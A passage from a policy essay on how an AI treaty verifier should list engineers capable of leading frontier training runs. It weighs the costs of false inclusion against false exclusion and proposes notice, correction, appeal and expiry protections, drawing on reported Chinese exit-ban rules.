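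An interview list could easily have a high *k*, because an unnecessary interview wastes only an afternoon, and leaving someone out might mean missing a secret project. Covering all 500 contributors could then be sensible. A ban on leaving the country or taking a new job can do lasting damage to a person's career and family, so each false inclusion does much more harm. That lowers *k* and makes the same 500-person list indefensible.

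The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval for trips abroad, however short. A false inclusion that restricts a family of four does much more harm than the single unit the table assigns it. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to rely on non-invasive checks, which would favour a long list with light duties. The treaty should also prohibit governments from using the list for anything beyond those duties. Otherwise, a state could use 500 names collected for interviews to restrict travel, including for the 462 people who could not lead a run.

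Governments will not agree on *k*. False inclusions mostly harm the person's home country, while false exclusions mostly harm its rival, so each government would tend to want a short list of its own people and a long list of the other side's. A reciprocal treaty moderates this, because any rule a government imposes on foreign engineers also applies to its own.

The arithmetic also gives every missed person equal weight, which is doubtful. If a secret project needed five experienced leads, the six people missed by the records rule could staff it, but the two missed by the contributor-list rule could not. A verifier that knew of such a minimum should focus less on the average harm per error and more on keeping the number of missed people below that minimum. With dozens of laboratories, however, missing even two people at each would put the total above five.

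For one person, the same reasoning gives a standard of proof. If *p* is the probability that they are capable, covering them is worthwhile when:

*p* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

When *k* is 200, a probability of 0.5% is enough, so the lower tier's 0.9% passes. When *k* is 1, the probability has to exceed 50%. Nobody could measure these probabilities exactly, but the formula explains why taking someone's passport requires stronger evidence than making a phone call.

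### Notice, correction, appeal and removal

An experience threshold mostly covers people who have done nothing wrong, so they need at least the protections a suspect would expect. China's new exit rules, in force since September 2026 and separate from the reported list of AI professionals, are more selective. According to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), the authorities can use the new technology provision only against citizens who have broken export-control or similar rules and may endanger industrial or technological security, so a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough. An experience threshold covers people because of their occupation and requires neither condition.

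Each covered person should receive written notice that identifies the qualifying runs, summarises the evidence, lists their duties and gives the date on which those duties end. Under the Chinese rules, officials normally have to give written notice of an exit ban, but the Chiang Rai Times article *China Unveils Sweeping Border Rules That Spark Global Debate* reports an exception for national security and criminal investigations. People may therefore learn of a ban only at the airport. A verifier could claim a similar exception in nearly every case, because the whole treaty concerns national security. It should be allowed to withhold details such as a whistleblower's identity, but not the fact that someone is on the list.

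Some mistakes are factual and can be corrected without a hearing. The verifier may have confused two people with the same name or recorded the wrong start date for an engineer. A small office could settle these within two weeks using payroll records and identity documents. It should also notify every government that received the wrong entry, since correcting the central copy would not correct theirs.

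**Appeal.** Disputes about what someone decided take longer, and people who did not make the original ruling should hear them. Light duties such as an interview could continue during the appeal, but any restriction on work or travel should wait for the result unless the verifier can show an urgent reason. The person should see the evidence and be able to call colleagues as witnesses, though the panel would have to allow for the fact that an employer may want its best engineer to win. Governments could also overload the system by having everyone appeal at once. If 300 of the 500 contributors appealed and each hearing took a day, one panel would need more than a working year. Limiting full hearings to the upper tier would cap them at 60.

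The version of Article IX in If Anyone Builds It has a confidentiality clause that protects individuals as well as states. That clause would have to cover appeals too, because an engineer might argue that a named colleague made the decisions, and publishing that defence could expose the colleague and the company's methods.

Entries on the list should expire automatically unless the verifier renews them with current reasons. If people had to apply for removal, some would stay listed because they did not know how to apply or feared attracting attention. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports exit bans of six months to three years for people who engaged in illegal activities abroad, but The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the regulation sets no duration for bans over export control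 violations. Under an open-ended ban, an engineer could not tell a prospective employer when she would be free to travel.

A long halt might justify keeping experienced leads on the list for more than the usual five years, but each renewal should still be a fresh decision that the person can appeal. The verifier could also reduce a lead's duties in stages. A lead who has not worked on training for three years might move to the lower tier, then leave the list two years later if nothing has changed. When someone leaves, the verifier should tell governments that hold copies of the entry to delete them, and keep only a sealed record in case of a later dispute. Anyone the verifier listed by mistake should also be able to have that sealed record destroyed.
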